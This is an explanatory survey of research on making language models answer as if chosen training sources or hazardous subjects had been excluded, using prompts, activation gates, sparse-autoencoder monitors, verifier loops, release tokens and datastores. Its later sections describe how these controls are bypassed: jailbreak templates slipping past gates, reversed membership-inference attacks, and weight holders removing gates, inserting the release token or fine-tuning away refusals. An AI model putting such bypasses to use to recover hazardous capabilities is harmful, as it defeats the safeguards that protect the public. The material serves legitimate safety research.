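# Excluding chosen training sources from a language model at inference time as a safety control

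## What does it mean for a model to answer without a source?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text from a large collection of documents. Excluding a training source at inference time means making the model answer as if certain documents had never been in that collection. "Inference" means running a finished model, so the choice of what to exclude is made when someone uses the model, not before training starts. A *source* is an identifiable set of documents, such as one publisher's archive or one scraped website. A *subject* is a field of knowledge, such as virology, that many sources may cover. A developer might want to exclude either one, but excluding a source is quite different from excluding a subject.

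A language model doesn't store its training sources as separate records, so it can't exclude a source by skipping its records, as a database can. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the first reason to doubt that anyone can cleanly delete information from a finished model. The easiest way to see why is to follow one document through training.

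### How a document ends up in the weights

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows and computes a *loss*, a number for how badly the prediction went. For a document of $T$ tokens the loss is the average

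$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A token that the model rated at 99% adds about 0.01 to the sum, and one rated at 1% adds about 4.6. The program then works out whether to raise or lower each of the model's adjustable numbers (its *weights*, or parameters) to reduce the loss. Together, these directions are called the *gradient*. The program adjusts the weights slightly in those directions, then takes the next batch of documents and adjusts the same weights again.

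Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main parts each. The attention part lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that a document's gradient in either part is the sum of small contributions from all its tokens. Training on the document therefore shifts a huge number of weights slightly, on top of the shifts from the rest of the training data.

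Even the size of that shift depends on what the model learned before. Yu and colleagues show that the usual gradient carries a factor of $(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave to the right token. An article that repeats a fact the model can already predict therefore barely moves the weights on that fact, though the same article would have moved them much more earlier in training. This means a document's contribution to the network is not a fixed quantity that can be subtracted later.

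It is hard to remove a fact from a model by finding and deleting the weights that matter most for it. According to *AI Engram* (2026), one weight matrix supports many concepts at once, with no obvious mapping from weights to particular memories. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested a method for locating stored facts and found that the location it gave was no guide to which layers to edit. According to *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), well-connected facts share their supporting weights with many others, so training against a group of such facts repeatedly affects the same shared weights. Even word-for-word memory of ordinary prose becomes mixed with general language ability, which is why *Memorization Sinks* (2025) looks for ways to isolate it during training instead of afterwards.

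It is also hard to trace an answer back to the training documents behind it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated how the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters would change if a given passage were added to the training set. They found that influence was spread over many passages rather than concentrated in a few. This evidence is suggestive, because they searched only a fraction of the corpus and warn that the method matches real retraining poorly.

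In a more controlled test, Yu and colleagues taught a model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents were responsible for each one. With one document per fact, a standard tracing method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents. With fifty documents per fact, it recovered under 10%. Better scoring raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods, so the tracing methods were responsible for a good part of the failure. But even a perfect list of responsible documents would not show which weights to delete.

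### Why ordinary experts do not help

One common design looks as if it might solve the problem. In a *mixture of experts*, each layer's feed-forward part becomes a set of smaller networks, the experts, plus a router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of chosen experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives it. The pools can be large: *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 experts for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi-K2. If one expert had learned from medical journals and another from GitHub, excluding GitHub would just mean barring the router from one expert.

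Experts don't divide up that way by themselves. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) ran about 10 million tokens from 16 labelled parts of the Pile, a public training corpus, through the open model gpt-oss-20b. A few experts leaned heavily towards GitHub or arXiv, but most drew on each part at close to its share of the corpus. For each expert, the team also took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and grouped them by meaning, which gave 11.3 clusters on average. An expert with one coherent field would give a single cluster, and random assignment about 16.6.

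Load balancing may be part of the explanation. Developers usually penalise a router that overuses some experts. If a batch of training text is mostly medical, the penalty pushes the router to spread medical tokens across all the experts.

Researchers still disagree about what experts specialise in. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds fine-grained specialists, including one for legal and patent citations, and *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) finds that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model favour either Hebrew or English. But a language or a citation style is not a source, and all sources still share the attention weights. For experts or modules to correspond to chosen data, developers have to train them that way, as Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) did for sources in *FlexOlmo* and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) did for subjects in *Modular Pretraining Enables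 Access Control*.

### Three claims that sound alike

A company that says its model "does not use" a newspaper's archive could mean one of three things. *Silence* means that the model does not state what is in the archive. *No lookup* means that no text from the archive enters the model's input while it answers, whether from a search engine or from a *datastore*, a searchable collection outside the weights. *No influence* means that the answer would have been the same if the archive had never been in the training data.

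Silence is the easiest result to achieve, but it is the weakest evidence that the model is answering without the source. A filter that blocks every sentence from the archive produces silence but leaves the weights unchanged, which is why Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object to calling such filters "unlearning". *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that even after the weights are changed, a model can stop producing the unwanted content while the information remains recoverable from its internal activity.

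In one sense, a model answers without a source when it does not look that source up. An engineer can check this by inspecting what goes into the model. The model still has its *parametric knowledge*, which is whatever it can recall from its weights without looking anything up. If an engineer disconnects a newspaper's archive from the search tool, a model that trained on the archive may still recite it.

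Conversely, a model can state content from a source that had no influence on it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages whose second half the model could reproduce exactly from the first. They deleted those passages from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches reduced this to about 1%.

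The 40% figure has ordinary explanations. Many of the passages had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, and others were patterns, such as counting, that any decent model could continue. But near-duplicates are normal in web text, so a model reciting an article does not show that it learned the text from the publisher's own copy.

### The never-saw model

The full training data $D$ consists of the *forget set* $F$, whose influence should be absent, and the *retain set* $D \setminus F$, which is everything else. The standard of comparison is the *never-saw model*, which the same training procedure would produce from the retain set alone. Exclusion succeeds to the extent that the model with $F$ switched off behaves like the never-saw model.

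Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the documents), so the standard is really a whole distribution of models. One common definition borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result may reveal about any one record. For every set $S$ of possible outcomes it requires

$$\Pr[M_{\text{excluded}} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_{\text{never-saw}} \in S] + \delta$$

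and the same with the two models swapped. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two are statistically identical. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10% likelier under one than under the other. The outcomes can be weights or answers. For a switch that someone flips at inference time, answers are the sensible choice.

Success is measured relative to a model that was never trained on the excluded source. If that model gets 60% of a set of questions right, the model with the source excluded should also get about 60%. A model that refuses every question fails the test, because the model that never saw the source would have answered.

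The standard has two practical weaknesses. First, full retraining is costly. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call it generally infeasible for large models, and the field mostly settles for weaker goals. Second, somebody has to decide where the forget set ends. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer can remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman it finds, but must still decide whether photographs of people in Halloween costumes count. Either answer is reasonable, and each gives a different never-saw model.

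### One source or a whole subject: three facts

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes removing a source from removing a subject. It uses "untraining" to mean removing the influence of the particular documents in the forget set. "Unlearning" treats those documents as samples of a broader subject and aims for a model that was never trained on any example of that subject.

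An invented case shows how far apart these aims are. Source A is the newsletter of a small research station that studies the (fictitious) Tarn virus. Source B is a virology textbook with a chapter on the virus. Source C is a dairy handbook that never mentions it. The newsletter prints three facts:

- The station's 2019 survey found the virus in 14 of 200 bats. This appears nowhere else.
- Bats carry the virus. The textbook repeats this.
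- Pasteurising milk destroys the virus. No other source puts it that way, but the textbook has the virus dying after ten minutes at 60 °C, and the handbook has pasteurisation holding milk at 63 °C for thirty minutes.

| Question | Success when excluding source A | Success when excluding the subject |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the 200 bats had the virus? | No better than a guess | No better than a guess |
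| Which animal carries it? | "Bats"; a refusal is a failure | No better than a guess |
| Does pasteurisation destroy it? | "Yes", as often as a model trained on B and C works it out | No better than a guess from general knowledge of heat and viruses |
| How hot does pasteurised milk get? | "63 °C" | "63 °C"; losing this is collateral damage |

Triantafillou and colleagues use the memorisation score, which is the chance of a right answer with an example in the training data minus the chance without it. The same score can be calculated for a whole source. If a model trained on all three sources gets the survey question right 90% of the time, and one trained without the newsletter gets it right 2% of the time, the newsletter's score on that question is 88 points. If the figures for the bat question are 95% and 94%, its score is one point. Excluding the newsletter should lower accuracy on each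 question by that amount and no more. Excluding the subject should lower accuracy to nearly zero on both questions, so the textbook chapter has to be excluded as well. The two aims would coincide only if the newsletter held all the text about the virus.

The pasteurisation question is difficult because the model can deduce the answer from other facts. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) studies such cases with invented families: "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross" follows from who her husband is and who Wyatt's father is. Blocking the deduction means removing one of the supporting facts, and there is usually more than one option. For more than half the facts in the dataset, the paper reports between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts whose removal would work. This isn't a problem when the aim is to exclude a source, because the never-saw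 model is free to reason from what it has left. But when the aim is to exclude a subject, someone has to choose which facts to remove, since the data doesn't determine the choice.

Some subjects have no clear boundary. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that their definition covers only concepts that correspond to a well-defined part of the training data. That includes a chapter on one virus, but probably not the ability to plan an experiment.

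### What each motive requires

In AI safety, the most familiar motive for excluding sources is hazardous content. Knowledge that helps make vaccines overlaps with knowledge that helps make biological weapons, and a developer may want a model to help with vaccines but not weapons. The target here is a subject, whichever sources taught it. Strictly, it would be enough for the model to withhold the knowledge, provided it did so even under determined attack. Roland and colleagues argue that refusals and output filters leave the capability intact and so remain open to such attacks. This pushes developers towards the stronger aim of a model that no training data on the subject has influenced.

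With untrusted content, the worry is that someone planted documents to change how the model behaves. Keeping the model from mentioning the planted text is almost no help, since the text could still affect its behavior. The exclusion therefore has to remove the source's influence on the model. If the developer has found only some of the planted documents, removing just those may leave the effect in place, and the task becomes more like excluding a subject.

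Licence and consent cases are less clear-cut, because the claim depends on what the rights holder agreed to. An objection to verbatim copying requires silence. If a licence has lapsed for search but not for training, the requirement is no lookup. Someone who withdraws consent to training itself is asking for no influence, and Bogen and colleagues doubt that suppression alone would satisfy a law requiring removal. Yoon and colleagues give a good test case, in which a model trains on somebody's worked mathematics solutions without permission. Blocking those solutions in the output does not address the owner's complaint if the model's general skill at mathematics came from them. If the never-saw model would have had the same skill, the owner has no complaint about influence.

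### Why choose at inference time

The straightforward way to prevent a source from influencing a model is *data filtering*, which means leaving its documents out before training starts. This produces a model that has never seen the source, rather than an approximation of one. But it fixes one set of sources and subjects per training run. Shi and colleagues call the standard practice a "one-time decision", but the reasons for excluding data can change over time or differ between uses. A hospital's right to use certain records may expire. A licence may allow research but forbid commercial use. Toxic text is useful to a team building a toxicity detector but unwelcome in a public chatbot.

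Roland and colleagues call the set of capabilities that a deployment should have its *capability profile*. With filtering, each profile requires training and serving a separate model. If a developer can allow or withhold each of four subjects independently, there are 16 possible profiles, and with ten subjects there are 1,024. A developer working at the scale of the largest models would struggle to pay for more than a few of these models.

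## Can a model be told or steered to ignore what it learned from a source?

The easiest way to exclude a source at inference time is to tell the model in the prompt to answer as if it had never read that material. This takes one sentence per request and no access to the weights. Researchers have mostly tested it with dates, because people who study forecasting want to try models on past events whose outcomes the models have already learned. Telling a model to use only what people knew before 2019 amounts to telling it to ignore every document written since.

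Instructing a model to ignore information by date is probably easier than by publisher. A fact about an election usually comes with its date, but nothing in the model records which newspaper the fact came from. If instructions fail for dates, they are unlikely to work for publishers.

### Prompted cutoffs

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote three sets of questions. The 675 factual questions ask about the state of the world, such as who is president of the United States, with a cutoff in 2022. The 303 semantic questions ask what a word means. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The 689 counterfactual questions ask about things that a later event changed. With a cutoff in 2018, the right year for the Tokyo Olympics is 2020, because the pandemic has not yet moved them to 2021.

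The instruction, tried in two wordings on DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o, worked on average for about 82.5% of the factual questions, 70.0% of the semantic ones and 19.2% of the counterfactual ones. The semantic figure is generous because any shift towards the older meaning counts as a success.

The counterfactual questions come closest to testing for *no influence*, because they don't mention the pandemic but require the model to answer as if it had never heard of it. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer did much better on these questions, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding on 70–72% and OpenAI's o3 on 48–53%.

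Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve the instruction. Their Self-Recall prompt makes the model first state its cutoff in one short sentence. Their Question-Recall prompt makes it first recall a few relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. Using both in that order raised the share of correct counterfactual answers from 39.0% to 58.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, and from 50.5% to 66.4% for GPT-4o. Asking for ordinary step-by-step reasoning often lowered that share, to 25.1% for GPT-4o. Asai and colleagues suspect that open-ended reasoning brings up the facts the model is supposed to ignore.

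The absolute success rates are a rough guide because they seem to depend heavily on the choice of questions. With the same basic instruction, and counting any changed answer as a success, GPT-4o scored 14.4% in the 2025 study and 56.7% in the 2026 one. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference.

They also built a new test from 900 historical events since the 13th century. The model must say whether an event ever occurred, with the cutoff set between zero and nine years before it. The combined prompts raised Llama's success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%, so it still failed about one direct question in ten. The right answer is always "no", so a model that leans towards "no" would also do well.

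### Forecasting an outcome the model already knows

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, compared pretended ignorance with real ignorance in nine language models. They used about 470 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so the models had probably seen the outcomes. The rest resolved after the latest cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models would do no better on the earlier questions than on the later ones.

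They scored each forecast with the Brier score,

$$B = (p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets of questions and left 52% of it. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data covers elections and wars so heavily.

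The later questions seem to have been only slightly harder, since human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored a worse 0.204, even though it did slightly better than DeepSeek on questions that were new to both.

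The leak rarely showed in the models' written reasoning. An automated audit found no reference to later events in more than 98% of the reasoning written under the instruction. In one example, a Gemini model had to forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would reach a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It wrote that such ceasefires are rare, suggested 10–20% as a rough anchor, and answered 4%. It is unclear from the text whether that answer came from good judgement or from memory. Models trained specifically for reasoning referred to later events slightly less often than other models but had larger gaps (0.086 against 0.064).

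This seems to conflict with the success of reasoning models on the Olympics question. One possible explanation is that a model can answer that question by recalling the pandemic, noticing that it came after the cutoff, and working out what people had expected beforehand. The model would then be using the excluded knowledge to reach the right answer. The same method doesn't work for a forecast, because knowing the outcome can shift the model's probability without appearing as a separate step.

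### Personas that should not know a product

Some companies use language models to play survey respondents, including people who have never heard of the product. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, tested whether a model can play such a person. For each obscure real item, they invented a fake one with a similar-looking name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. They told the persona that it had never heard of the real one, and had it rate both on scales from 1 to 7. Five commercial models produced 145,560 ratings in total.

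When asked directly, the personas denied knowing the real items every time, in 96 questions on each of two models. But across 88 pairs, they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points above their twins. Items with a bad record seemed to show no effect on average because two opposite effects cancelled out. The personas rated real household chemicals and food additives 0.36 points below their twins, on questions that asked fairly directly about the documented hazard, but rated real companies and civic organisations 0.44 points above theirs.

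The leak is small compared with the effect of openly using the knowledge. An expert persona's scores for good and bad items differed by at least 2.8 points. Some of the apparent leak may come from the names themselves, since a real word can look more plausible than an invented one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate this effect from leaked knowledge. Still, a developer who checked only whether the persona said it knew the item would have found nothing wrong.

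### Steering the model away from a topic

An instruction to ignore a source relies on the model to suppress the right material. A gate moves part of that job to a separate program, which decides whether a request touches the excluded material and intervenes only if it does. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes GUARD-IT, a gated method that changes the model's internal activity but not its weights.

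The preparation happens once for each forget set:

1. A small text encoder turns every document in the forget set into a vector, and a clustering program groups documents on similar topics.
2. The language model processes the documents while the software records the *hidden state* at one early layer. This is the list of numbers that the layer passes on to the next.
3. The software averages the hidden states in each cluster to get one direction per topic. It does the same for the retain set to get a reference direction.

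When a request arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector and compares it with the centre of each cluster. If no similarity reaches a threshold (0.55 in the main experiments), the model runs unchanged. Otherwise the software averages the directions of the matching topics, removes the part that lies along the retain direction, and rescales the result to a typical length. Calling that vector $\hat v$, it replaces each hidden state $h$ with

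$$h' = (h - \alpha \hat v)\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h - \alpha \hat v\rVert}$$

The fraction restores the hidden state's original length, so only its direction changes. For example, if $h = (3, 4)$, $\hat v = (5, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, subtracting $\alpha \hat v$ from $h$ gives $(2, 4)$. Rescaling this to the original length of 5 gives about $(2.24, 4.47)$, which is rotated roughly ten degrees away from the topic direction.

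Turani and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and must then forget some of them. A statistical test compares how the treated model and TOFU's never-saw model rate right answers against wrong ones, and a p-value above 0.05 counts as indistinguishable. With 1% of the authors excluded, GUARD-IT's p-value was 0.77 on a model with one billion parameters. When the researchers kept the gate but replaced the turn with an instruction to refuse, the p-value was 0.003, so the turn does something that a refusal doesn't. With 5% of the authors excluded, GUARD-IT also failed, with a p-value of 0.0014. The larger set makes differences easier to detect, so the earlier pass may partly reflect a small sample.

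The MUSE benchmark includes a model that was never trained on a chosen set of real news articles. GUARD-IT nearly matched that model on word-for-word recall of the articles (19.9 against 20.8), but it scored 0.7 on questions about their content, while the comparison model scored 33.1. GUARD-IT seems to suppress the topic even where the model learned it from other text. This is too much for excluding a source, but closer to what a developer wants when excluding a subject.

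The usual test of whether a model ignores a subject is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. GUARD-IT lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by less than one point.

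The gate is the weak point because any request it misses reaches the original model. It fired on 86% of questions about the excluded authors, and on 74% after the researchers wrapped the questions in common jailbreak templates. Turani and colleagues also ran five attacks that guess whether a text was in the training data, scored so that 0.5 is chance. The scores of four attacks fell from nearly 1.0 to about 0.25, but an attacker who reverses the guesses would score about 0.75. Excluded text remains detectable because the turn makes the model assign it a lower probability than text that was never in its training data.

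### Watching the answer as it forms

GUARD-IT's gate checks only the request. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIA, which monitors the model's internal activity while the model writes. ARIA uses *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that convert a hidden state into a long list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a turn of phrase.

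ARIA tracks how often each feature is active, its highest value so far, and its highest value in the first 64 tokens. A simple classifier turns these numbers into a score for how likely the answer is to concern the excluded material. If the score is above a threshold, the system replaces the answer with "I don't know"; otherwise, the original model continues unchanged.

Li, Duan and colleagues prove that the average leakage is at most $\epsilon_f L_{\max}$, where $\epsilon_f$ is the share of relevant cases the classifier misses and $L_{\max}$ is the worst possible leakage. A classifier that misses 2% of cases therefore limits average leakage to at most 2% of the maximum. The proof assumes the replacement answer leaks nothing. The miss rate must also be measured on requests like those users will send, which is hard when some users are attackers.

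On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, ARIA lowered two small models' accuracy from about 32% to 0%, and it lowered their MMLU scores by 0.5 and 1.4 points. The 0% suggests the models were refusing to answer, since guessing would score about 25%. On TOFU, the test easily distinguished a model using ARIA from one never trained on the excluded data (p = 0.0001).

The features also helped explain some false alarms. One feature behind them responds to openings such as "The correct command", which are common in the forget set. The classifier had partly learned the style of the questions and answers rather than their subject.

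### Revising an answer until a checker accepts it

In *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) check the finished answer instead. A second language model, the verifier, scores each draft from 0 to 10 for how well it avoids the excluded information. If the score reaches a threshold (9 in their calibration tests), the system returns the draft. Otherwise, the first model receives the verifier's criticism and writes another draft.

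Some questions would take a very long time to pass, so the system needs a limit on the number of tries. To set it, the researchers run the loop on $m$ calibration prompts and record how many tries each one needs. They choose an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$ and take the $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest count as the limit. With 99 prompts and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is the 90th smallest. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the data, then gives

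$$\Pr[V(y) \ge \lambda] \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $V(y)$ is the verifier's score for the returned answer and $\lambda$ is the threshold.

This guarantee applies to the verifier's average score on new prompts from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, not to any particular question. The system could fail on every question about one person and still meet the target. An attacker's prompts don't come from the calibration distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. It also doesn't establish whether the source influenced the answer. When the system reaches its limit, it returns the best-scoring draft so far, even if that draft scores below the threshold.

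Mistakes by the verifier weaken the guarantee further. If the verifier is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the answer, the bound on truly acceptable answers drops to $(1-\alpha)(1-\epsilon)$. When $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ are both 10%, the bound is 81%. A developer can raise it by choosing a smaller $\alpha$, but if the verifier is wrong 10% of the time, the bound reaches 90% only when $\alpha$ is zero.

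In experiments with a target of 90%, the share of answers that passed ranged from 80.7% to 96.4%, and the average number of tries ranged from about 3 to 20. In one example, the model had to exclude J.K. Rowling and answer when the first Harry Potter book came out. It needed 21 tries, and its final answer still placed the first book of a popular fantasy series for young readers in the late 1990s.

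The verifier's prompt also contained the correct answer so that it could recognise a leak, but a verifier would often lack that answer in practice. A deployed system would have to get it from somewhere, possibly from the excluded source. If it came from there, the verifier's criticism could carry the source's content back into the first model's prompt, and the developer could no longer claim *no lookup*.

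### Releasing knowledge with a special token

Token Inoculation, the method in *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026), teaches a model when to use its hazardous knowledge. A program scores each sentence in a collection of biology papers by how much more closely it resembles text about manipulating organisms than text about patients and public health. The program puts a special token before the high-scoring sentences, about 40% of the total, and the model trains on the marked text. The model then trains on hazardous questions, learning to answer correctly when the token precedes the answer and to refuse when the token is absent.

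The provider normally serves the model without the token. Served this way, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B scored 17.9% on the biology part of WMDP, down from 79.2%, while an average of its MMLU scores fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training on the refusals without the marked answers lowered the biology score further, to 1.9%, but cut the MMLU average to 47.9%.

In a separate test with chat-style prompts, the model scored 80.4% on the biology questions when the provider supplied the token and 10.1% when it did not. Typing the token themselves did not help users, because the provider inserts it at the start of the model's reply, where a user's message cannot put it. The main drawback is that the restriction also affects neighbouring fields. Without the token, the model refused 25.3% of ordinary virology questions.

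Lee, Han and Yun also varied the share of marked training answers that were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more of the hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions while answering harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs). The withheld knowledge therefore helps shape what the model does even when the token is absent, so Token Inoculation can't support a claim that this knowledge has no influence.

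### Limiting the computation

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, borrow the security principle of least privilege, which gives each request only the access it needs. In their design, a monitor collects signals about a request, such as its apparent risk. An allocator turns these signals into a privilege level $g$, and an enforcer limits the model's computation to that level.

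To make this possible, they replace selected weight matrices with the product of two others, $B$ and $A$, and use only the first $g$ terms of the product:

$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} B_{(:,i)}\,A_{(i,:)}$$

Each term multiplies one column of $B$ by one row of $A$. The model uses all its terms at the highest $g$ and fewer at lower levels. Cutting terms from a finished model without further training damages it badly, so the researchers fine-tune it at both the full level and a randomly chosen lower level in every training step.

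In a one-billion-parameter model, lowering $g$ hurt performance on hard bracket-matching problems more than on easy ones. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, some settings for individual blocks lowered accuracy in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, with little effect on other subjects. Both models are very small by current standards. The terms also don't correspond to sources, because all of them, including those that stay switched on, come from training on all the data. Rauba and colleagues warn that users may be able to recover suppressed capabilities through prompting or fine-tuning.

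### Which claims the methods support

| Method | *Silence* | *No influence* |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Often, for direct questions | No; forecasts and ratings still reflect the knowledge |
| GUARD-IT | When the gate fires | Matches a never-saw model only on small forget sets; suppresses too much on news |
| ARIA | When the classifier fires | No; refuses where a never-saw model would guess |
| Conformal revision | At a chosen average rate, as judged by the verifier | No |
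| Token Inoculation | Mostly, while the provider withholds the token | No; the knowledge improves the refusals |
| Least privilege | Partial, for some subjects in small models | Not tested against a never-saw model |

None of these methods establishes *no lookup*, so the table leaves it out.

Suppressing what a model learned from a source, without removing it, may be enough for a company that keeps the model on its own servers, because the company can run the gate on every request and withhold the token. This stops working once somebody else has the weights. Anyone who downloads a model protected by GUARD-IT or ARIA can run it without the gate, which Turani and colleagues state recovers the original model. The new owner can also insert the token into a Token Inoculation model and get the 80.4% score without further training, or set $g$ to its maximum in a least-privilege model.

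Fine-tuning through a provider's interface is less clear-cut, because the provider can keep its gate in place while the user changes the model behind it. When Li, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned their two models further with ARIA still running, the cybersecurity scores stayed at or below 0.25%. Token Inoculation has no separate gate. A user could fine-tune on hazardous questions and answers without the token, and because the model has already learned the subject, the training would only have to undo the refusals. A developer who wants to release the weights or let users fine-tune freely must therefore either change what the weights contain or keep the source out of them from the start.

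## What happens if the source is kept in a database instead of the weights?

A developer can keep a source out of the weights and still use it by putting its text in a datastore. The developer can then exclude the source by deleting or disconnecting its part of the datastore, without any training. Min, Gururangan and colleagues built a model this way in *SILO Language Models* (2023), mainly to address copyright concerns.

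"SILO Language Models" sorted text by licence. Its main model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, was trained only on public-domain text and text under permissive software licences. This training data came to about 100 billion tokens, 59% of them code and 27% legal documents. Riskier text, such as news, recent books, private emails and clinical notes, went into datastores that the model could search but was never trained on.

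Without a datastore, the model predicted the riskier text poorly. Min and colleagues measured this with *perplexity*, which is $e^{\mathcal{L}}$ for a loss of $\mathcal{L}$. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The model's perplexity was 19.0 across eight kinds of text, most of them unlike its training data. Pythia, a model of similar size trained on the Pile (which contains a lot of copyrighted text), had a perplexity of 11.3. Adding a datastore closed about 90% of this gap, but only with one of the two retrieval methods they tried.

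### Two ways to use a datastore

The familiar method is retrieval into the prompt. Software finds the stored passage most similar to the user's text and adds it to the model's input, and the model processes it like any other text. This works with any model, including one a developer can access only through a provider's interface.

The nearest-neighbour method, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generalization through Memorization*, changes the model's output instead:

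1. The model processes all the text in the datastore once. For every token, the software stores a vector representing the text before it, together with the token itself.
2. While the model is answering, the software compares the vector for the text so far with the stored vectors and retrieves the closest ones (1,024 in the original experiments).
3. Each retrieved entry adds weight to the token it holds, and closer entries add more. This gives a second set of probabilities for the next token, $p_{\text{kNN}}$.
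4. The software mixes these with the model's own probabilities, $p_{\text{LM}}$:

$$p = \lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}} + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the datastore counts. Khandelwal and colleagues got the best results with 0.25 when the datastore held the same Wikipedia text that the model had trained on, and with 0.65 when a Wikipedia-trained model had to predict books. (Min and colleagues put $\lambda$ on the other term, so their values run the opposite way.)

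Take the invented Tarn virus again, and suppose that the weights have never seen the newsletter or the textbook. Asked which animal carries the virus, the model gives "bats" a probability of 0.02. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the result depends on what is in the datastore:

| Datastore | $p_{\text{kNN}}$ | Final probability of "bats" |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the newsletter | 0.8 | 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.215 |
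| Newsletter deleted, nothing similar left | 0 | 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.015 |
| Newsletter deleted, textbook passage left | 0.3 | 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.09 |

After the deletion, the system gives 0.015, exactly what it would have given if nobody had ever added the newsletter, because the weights and the rest of the datastore are the same. No method in the previous section can guarantee this match. The 0.09 is also correct for excluding the newsletter, but excluding the subject would mean finding and deleting the textbook passage too.

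### What SILO gained and what it could remove

The nearest-neighbour method reduced SILO's average perplexity from 19.0 to 12.0, closing 91% of the gap with Pythia. Retrieval into the prompt reduced it only to 16.9, closing 27% of the gap. To find out why some of the gap remained, Min and colleagues swapped parts of their model with parts of Pythia. The vectors used for searching remained effective on unfamiliar text, but the model's own predictions did not. Retrieval into the prompt depends entirely on those predictions, since the model has to interpret the retrieved passage by itself.

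The 90% figure somewhat overstates how well SILO does. The average is raised by some kinds of text on which SILO easily beat Pythia, such as clinical notes (a perplexity of 6.6 against 13.1), but on books SILO closed only 28% of the gap with Pythia. Each test also used a datastore built from the same kind of text as the test. Pythia improves with a datastore too, so a developer who keeps text out of the weights still loses some performance.

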